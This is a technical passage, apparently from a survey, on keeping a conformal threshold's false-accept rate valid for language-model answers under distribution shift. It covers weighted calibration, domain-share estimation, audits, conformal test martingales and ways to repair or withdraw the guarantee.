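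They tested the method on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 16 open models. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. The nonconformity score was 1 minus the model's probability for the answer, so the experiment did not test activation probes.

For every model, the unweighted method's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and for several models its median coverage was below 90%. The weighted method had higher median coverage for all 16 models and fewer pairs with low coverage, though some remained. Its prediction sets were modestly larger. Results were similar with three embedding models and three types of classifier. Values of λ below the largest calibration weight led to too many misses on some pairs, while larger values quickly increased the size of the sets.

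Lin and colleagues point out that coverage improved most where the unweighted method had done worst, and interpret this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift. A uniformly stricter threshold could produce a similar pattern, because coverage that is already close to 100% has little room to rise. A comparison with an unweighted method tuned to give sets of the same average size would distinguish between the two explanations.

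### Domain classifiers and similarity weights

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that calibration and test data are mixtures of the same domains in different proportions. In its first two methods, a classifier estimates which domain an input belongs to, whereas the classifier described earlier estimates which sample it came from. Both methods use the calibration data to calculate the coverage in each domain at a given threshold, then average these coverages, weighted by the classifier's domain probabilities. They choose the lowest threshold at which the average reaches the target. The first method uses the probabilities for the new input, and the second uses their average over the test set.

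Both methods have theorems that replace the known ratio with assumptions about the classifier. The second method requires the average predicted share of each domain to be right in every possible test mix. This is demanding if a test mix can consist of a single domain, though Wang and colleagues consider it easy to satisfy. For example, if the classifier gives trivia questions an average probability of 10% of being maths, the method will estimate a 10% share of maths even when users ask only trivia. The average can be right in that case only if the classifier gives every trivia question a 100% probability of being trivia.

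They tested these two methods on images, with 26 domains of three classes each and 100 random test mixes. The methods' coverage closely matched that of a method given the true proportions, while unweighted calibration fell below its 95% target in some mixes. Calibrating for the hardest domain avoided this but gave far more coverage than necessary.

The third method needs no domain labels and is the one tested on a language model. For each new question, it keeps only the calibration questions with the most similar embeddings and gives the closest of these more weight. In the image experiments, it kept the closest 10%. With the settings used there, weights can differ by a factor of only about four when similarities range from 0 to 1, so the filtering probably affects the results more than the weighting does.

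For the language test, Llama-3-8B answered questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K with greedy decoding, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Wang and colleagues calibrated only on wrong answers, aiming to flag a chosen share of them, which is equivalent to limiting the false-accept rate. The calibration pool contained 1,638 questions, half from each dataset, before they removed the correct answers. They then created 100 test sets with random proportions of the two datasets.

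On average, both the similarity-weighted method and the unweighted one flagged roughly the intended share of wrong answers. The unweighted average is not very informative, because the random proportions average out to about half trivia and half maths, as in the calibration pool. The variation between test sets is more informative, and it was smaller with similarity weights. A deployed system receives one mix of questions at a time, so less variation means a smaller risk of a high false-accept rate.

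This result is encouraging, but the test was easy for similarity weights. Trivia questions and school maths problems look very different, so the closest calibration questions will nearly always come from the same dataset as the test question, and the method comes close to calibrating each dataset separately. Both datasets were also in the calibration set, so the test does not show how the method handles a new kind of question.

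No theorem covers this third method. It replaces the density ratio with the assumption that questions with similar embeddings tend to come from the same domain. Wang and colleagues say that this assumption does not hold across all domains. The three confidence scores came from the model's outputs, not from an activation probe.

### Estimating domain shares for a model that keeps learning

Zhou and Cheng (2025), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, account for classifier errors when estimating domain shares. The paper, published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, studies models that train on one domain after another and may get worse at the earlier ones, so their error rates can differ widely between domains.

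Their method averages the embeddings of some questions from each domain to find its centre, then assigns every new question to the domain with the nearest centre. Calibration questions with known domains show how often this assignment goes wrong. Suppose it labels 10% of trivia questions and 80% of maths questions as maths, and 45% of users' questions get the maths label. If the true share of maths is s, then

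0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.8 × s = 0.45

so s is 50%. With more domains, the method solves a system of equations of the same kind. This removes the bias that affected the averaged classifier above, as long as the questions within each domain have not changed.

Zhou and Cheng divided TriviaQA into five domains by keyword and created test sets in which one domain had 3,000 questions and each of the others had 200 to 500. The estimated number of questions was off by 1% to 2% for the dominant domain and by 4% to 11% for the others. If the smaller domains had 350 questions each, these errors would lower coverage by at most about 2 percentage points under Lei and Candès' bound. The estimates were less accurate on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with errors of up to 24% for individual domains.

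Without weights, coverage was too high when the easiest domain dominated and too low when the hardest one did. Weighting brought coverage close to its target for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, as did resampling the calibration questions in the estimated proportions. The scores measured how often sampled answers agreed and how widely they varied, so the experiment did not test activation probes either.

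Instead of a known ratio, Zhou and Cheng assume that questions within each domain are exchangeable between calibration and use. Their proof still relies on the theorem for known ratios and does not account for errors in the estimated shares. Their weighted threshold also leaves out the new question's weight, so the finite-sample guarantee would not follow exactly even if the shares were correct. With about 5,000 calibration questions, this omission should usually have little effect.

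The method's formula weights each calibration question by its domain's estimated share of the test set. This is correct in the TriviaQA experiments because every domain had 1,000 calibration questions. With unequal numbers, the developer also has to divide by the domain's share of the calibration set. Without this step, trivia and maths questions in the two-domain example would get the same weight, and the shift would go uncorrected.

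Zhou and Cheng also have to generate new calibration answers after each round of training, because the model's answers change.

### No published test on probe scores

None of these experiments used an activation probe, and a brief search of preprints found no test of weighted conformal prediction on probe scores, although one may exist.

The methods could be applied to a probe, since weighted calibration accepts any score, but it is harder to predict whether they would keep the error rate near its target. Output-based scores, such as the agreement between sampled answers, may keep a similar meaning across subjects, while a probe's scores can stop predicting correctness on a new task.

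Azizian and colleagues held out one dataset at a time, and their experiment could be the basis for a direct test. A researcher would estimate weights from the held-out dataset's unlabelled questions, using activations, embeddings and probe scores in turn, and then grade the answers to find the false-accept rate on each dataset. Domain labels could not be tested this way, because a held-out dataset has no counterpart in the calibration data. Testing them would require every dataset to appear in both the calibration and test samples, with only the proportions changing.

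## Checking a deployed threshold and what to do when it fails

There seem to be no published tests of weighted calibration on probe scores, so a developer has to check a threshold on users' actual questions. Checks that use only the questions and the probe scores take little effort and can run every day, but measuring an error rate requires graded answers.

### Checks that need no labels

The simplest check is to compare the probe scores of the model's answers to users with those of all the calibration answers, right and wrong. Using only the wrong calibration answers would show a difference even without a shift, because the answers to users include right ones too.

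In the two-domain example, the acceptance rate at a threshold of 0.70 falls from 55.6% in calibration to 50.0% in use. With 4,167 calibration questions and 500 from users, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap at any cut-off, so it can also detect changes that don't affect the acceptance rate at 0.70. Because it covers every cut-off, it requires a gap of about 6.4 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level.

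A classifier like the one used to estimate density ratios can also detect shifts that don't show up in the scores, if the developer tests it on held-out questions. In the two-domain example, a classifier that uses only the subject would be right 70% of the time on equal numbers of questions from each source. If nothing had changed, it would classify at least 217 of 400 test questions correctly only about 5% of the time. But a classifier that uses activations may also pick up harmless differences, such as a new greeting in the prompt, so high accuracy is evidence that the inputs have changed but not that the error rate has.

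If the developer has estimated weights, a low effective sample size is a further warning. A high one can be misleading because it doesn't reflect kinds of questions missing from the calibration set. Suppose a fifth of users start asking about law, and the calibration set contains no law questions. The relative weights of the trivia and maths questions stay the same, so the effective sample size does too. A better way to find such a gap is to read the questions that the classifier most confidently assigns to users.

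### Why unlabelled checks can miss a failure

These checks use only questions, activations and scores, so they can't detect a change in the number of right answers if those three stay the same.

In the election example, more unlabelled questions or a better classifier would therefore not have revealed the rise in the false-accept rate.

### Auditing a random sample

To audit the threshold, the developer samples questions at random from everything users asked, including questions on which the system abstained. Graders apply the same standard as in calibration but use up-to-date reference answers, because old ones would hide the effect of the election.

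Suppose the developer audits 250 questions and finds 100 wrong answers, of which the system accepted 20. The threshold was supposed to let through 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the probability of 20 or more accepted answers would be

P(X ≥ 20) ≈ 0.002, where X follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability 0.1

The exact 95% confidence interval for the false-accept rate runs from 12.7% to 29.2%, so bad luck in the audit is a poor explanation.

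However, the calculation slightly overstates the evidence against the threshold, because the promised 10% is an average over calibration sets. If the developer calibrated on 199 wrong answers, accounting for this raises the probability from 0.2% to about 1.1%. The correction matters more in borderline cases. With 16 accepted answers instead of 20, it raises the probability from 4% to about 8%.

The same audit also measures the other error rates. If the system accepted 105 of the 150 right answers, the joint error is 20/250, or 8%, and the selective error is 20/125, or 16%. Grading only accepted answers would take less work and still measure the selective error, but not the false-accept rate, because the number of rejected wrong answers would be unknown.

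A developer who repeats the audit every week, using an independent test at the 5% level each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes.

### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale allows continuous checking with a fixed limit on false alarms. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, explains the method as a gambler who bets that the data are not exchangeable. For the false-accept rate, it works as follows:

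1. Grade a new answer. If it is wrong, rank its probe score among those of all the wrong answers so far, including the calibration answers.
2. Compute its conformal p-value, which is the share of these answers with higher scores, counting the answer itself as a tie and breaking ties at random.
3. Multiply the gambler's capital, which starts at 1, by a factor that depends on the p-value and on a bet placed beforehand.

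If the wrong answers are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy gains on average. Ville's inequality then gives

P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, no matter how often the developer looks.

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) multiply the gambler's capital at each step by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the gambler bets on small p-values, which here means unusually high scores. A p-value of 0.1 then multiplies the capital by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The method splits the starting capital equally among the three values of ε and redistributes 1% of the total evenly among them at every step, so the developer doesn't have to guess the direction of the change.

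In the bell-curve example, the scores of all wrong answers rose by one standard deviation. With a large calibration set, a gambler who bet everything on high scores from then on would typically gain about 24% per wrong answer and pass 100 after about 22 wrong answers. If 40% of answers are wrong, this takes about 55 graded questions.

An alarm is evidence against exchangeability, but it does not prove that the error rate is too high. Wrong answers may now score lower, which would make the threshold stricter than necessary. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence because, as Vovk points out, the method guarantees a limit on false alarms but not the power to detect a change.

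The scores also have to come from a fixed source. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions how useful the exchangeability assumption is when the monitored learner produces the scores and keeps adapting during use. A frozen model and probe avoid this problem. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding observations in randomly shuffled batches to avoid alarms about irrelevant patterns, such as the time of day.

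### How long detection takes

Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the stream to red wines. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the median delay before the alarm ranged from 55 to 720 wines for scores that used the quality labels. For one type of model, changing the score from the signed prediction error to its absolute value raised the median delay from 156 wines to 720.

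A score based only on each wine's distance from the nearest training example triggered an alarm after 29 wines. It needed no labels, but it would have triggered the alarm even if the predictions had stayed accurate.

Later changes are harder to detect because the capital usually shrinks before a change occurs. In their simulations, it typically fell to about 0.02 after 1,000 observations, so it would have to grow about 5,000-fold to reach 100. Once a change begins, the new examples also join the set that later examples are ranked against, so later examples gradually look more normal and the capital can stop growing.

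One remedy, called CUSUM, compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value. It guarantees a minimum average time before the first false alarm, which is weaker than guaranteeing a small chance of ever raising one.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the ordinary martingale's detection delay can grow in proportion to the length of the stable period before the change. The paper's alternative starts a new bet at every observation and combines the bets with weights that sum to at most 1. This still limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of that period's length. The theory assumes independent observations and a late change. In one simulation, the new method's median delay was up to about 350 times shorter.

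### Monitoring a weighted threshold

An ordinary martingale is a poor monitor for a threshold that already corrects for covariate shift, because it will raise an alarm about the shift itself. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaces the equal weights in the p-value with normalised density-ratio weights. The weighted martingale then tests whether the probability of each label given the input is unchanged and the estimated weights are correct, so an alarm is evidence that at least one of these conditions is false.

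Prinster and colleagues run a second martingale on the inputs alone to help find the cause. If only the input martingale rises, the weights have probably corrected for the change. If the weighted martingale rises too, they diagnose a covariate shift too severe for the weights to correct. If only the weighted martingale rises, they diagnose a change in the distribution of labels given the inputs.

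These diagnoses are only leads to investigate, because both martingales can also rise when the questions and the correct answers change together, as in the launch in a new country. If the input martingale misses a shift, bad weights can also look like a change in correctness.

The experiments used tabular data and images, not language models or probes. On medical expenditure data with a harmless shift, the ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and the weighted one did not. The table gives the range, across three tabular datasets, of average delays in detecting harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

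| Limit on false alarms | Martingale | Direct test of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| At most a 1% chance of ever raising one | 115–192 examples | 475–813 examples |
| At least 20,000 examples on average before one | 102–157 examples | 111–193 examples |

The martingales had a large advantage only under the strict limit. The direct test in the second row updates after every example, and a faster version that works in batches took longer to detect the change. If a probe's monitor needed 115 to 192 wrong answers, and 40% of answers were wrong, the developer would have to grade about 290 to 480 questions.

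The false-alarm limit also requires that new observations not depend on the order of earlier ones, given their values. Prinster and colleagues left this condition out of earlier versions of the paper. They say it holds for the covariate-shift test they use, so the correction does not affect their experiments.

### Recalibrating on new labels

The most reliable repair is to grade answers from the new source and calculate a new threshold from them. The probe can stay the same. The new threshold restores the original guarantee whatever kind of change occurred, provided later questions resemble the new calibration set.

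The audit may already have supplied enough data to set a new threshold. With 100 wrong answers and a 10% target, the new threshold is the 91st smallest score, which nine of the 100 exceed. If the answers are independent draws, reusing them because too many had high scores makes the new threshold stricter on average, so this selection does not break the 10% limit. The developer still needs a fresh sample to check the new threshold.

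If the mix of domains keeps changing, a separate threshold for each domain stays valid longer than a single shared one. This approach is called Mondrian conformal prediction. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) credit it to Vovk and colleagues and note that the groups cannot overlap. The system also needs each new question's domain to choose a threshold.

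When the system cannot tell which domain a question comes from, the developer can apply the strictest domain's threshold to every question. Each domain's false-accept rate is then at most 10%, and so is the rate for any mixture of those domains. In the two-domain example, maths requires a threshold above 0.80. At that threshold, the system accepts fewer than 1% of wrong trivia answers, but it probably also rejects many right ones. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of excess caution in their image experiments.

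### Preparing for shifts in advance

A developer who cannot label the new source can choose a threshold that allows for a shift up to a certain size. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, measure the size by how far the density ratios move away from 1. If a threshold accepts a share a of wrong answers in calibration, and the density ratios have a variance of at most v, the share accepted after the shift is at most

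a + √(v × a × (1 − a))

In the two-domain example, v is about 1.33 for the wrong answers. To keep the worst case at 10%, the threshold may accept only about 0.66% of wrong calibration answers, compared with 4% with exact weights. The limit is lower because we know how large the shift is but not which answers it makes more common.

The method only needs a bound on the change in the scores, so it can cover both new kinds of questions and changes in correctness. But the guarantee holds only if the true shift is no larger than the developer assumed. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate a plausible size for the shift, which they describe as heuristic.

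The method of Gibbs and colleagues lets the developer specify which shifts to prepare for instead of how large they may be. The threshold varies with features of the question, and the guarantee holds for every covariate shift in the chosen family at once. The groups that define the family may overlap, so a question can belong to both "maths" and "not in English".

Small groups can still get a very cautious threshold. Without randomisation, coverage in a group can exceed its target by up to

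number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of the data)

With ten groups and 999 wrong calibration answers, the limit for a group with a tenth of the data is 10 percentage points. For a 10% target, a limit this large does not rule out a threshold that accepts nothing. A randomised version gives exact coverage.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that developers usually don't know the right family and that the stronger guarantee can make prediction sets larger. The method also covers only covariate shifts. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to families in which inputs and labels change together, but developers still have to name the family beforehand.

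### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

If the data keep changing in unknown ways, a system can adjust its threshold as new data arrive. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the online method Gibbs and Candès published in 2021 allows arbitrary shifts but guarantees coverage only on average over the stream.

A simple rule for the false-accept rate works on the same principle. After each wrong answer, the system raises the threshold by 0.045 if it accepted the answer and lowers it by 0.005 if it rejected it. One acceptance cancels nine rejections, so the threshold stays level only when the system accepts one wrong answer in ten.

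If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold cannot move far outside that range, because the system accepts nothing when the threshold is above 1 and everything when it is below 0. After 1,000 wrong answers, the threshold's net movement is 0.05 × (accepted wrong answers − 100), which can be at most 1.05. The system has therefore accepted at most 121 of the wrong answers, or 12.1%, whatever order the questions came in.

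The rule also needs labels for questions the system abstains on. If graders checked only accepted answers, the threshold could rise but never fall, and the system might eventually accept nothing. The joint error does not require these labels, because an abstention cannot be an accepted wrong answer.

A long-run average also permits bad periods. The system can accept most wrong answers in one week and fewer later, but the later improvement does not help the people who relied on it that week.

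| Repair | Data needed | Promise kept |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration on the new source | Graded answers from that source | The original limit, until the next shift |
| Separate threshold per domain | Graded answers from every domain, and each new question's domain | The limit within each domain, for any mix |
| Strictest domain's threshold | Graded answers from every domain | The limit for any mix of those domains |
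| Worst case over bounded shifts | Old graded answers and an assumed maximum shift | The limit for every shift up to that size |
| Coverage over a family of shifts | Old graded answers and the features that define the family | The limit for every covariate shift in the family |
| Online adjustment | Continuous grading, usually including abstained questions | A long-run average over the stream |

### Choosing a repair or withdrawing the guarantee

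Sometimes a failed threshold cannot be repaired, for example when nobody can grade answers on a new subject or when the facts change faster than graders can work. The developer should then stop quoting the error limit for those questions, and the system can abstain on them or pass them to a person. If the system continues to answer them, the developer can report the latest audited error rate with its date and sample size, but should not present it as a limit on future errors.

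The same applies after an alarm until the new calibration is complete. Raising the threshold in the meantime will usually reduce the number of accepted errors, but by an unknown amount.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs have changed, but a large audit finds error within the target | A harmless shift | Keep the threshold and continue auditing |
| The shares of known domains have changed, but error within each domain is steady | A new mix of questions | Reweight by domain or use separate thresholds |
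| A classifier separates the sources almost perfectly, and the effective sample size collapses | Too little overlap | Abstain on unfamiliar questions, then recalibrate on the new source |
| Scores jump after a release, although users ask the same questions | A new prompt or model version | Undo the release, or rerun and regrade the calibration questions on the new version |
| The inputs look the same, but the audit finds too many accepted errors | Changed facts or a different grading standard | Check the grader and reference answers, then recalibrate on recent answers |
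| The audited rate is slightly too high, and the calibration set was small | An unlucky calibration set | Collect more calibration answers or set a stricter threshold |
| The error rate keeps rising and falling | Continuing change | Adjust online and promise only a long-run average |
| Users ask new kinds of questions, and nobody can grade the answers | No relevant calibration data | Withdraw the guarantee for those questions |
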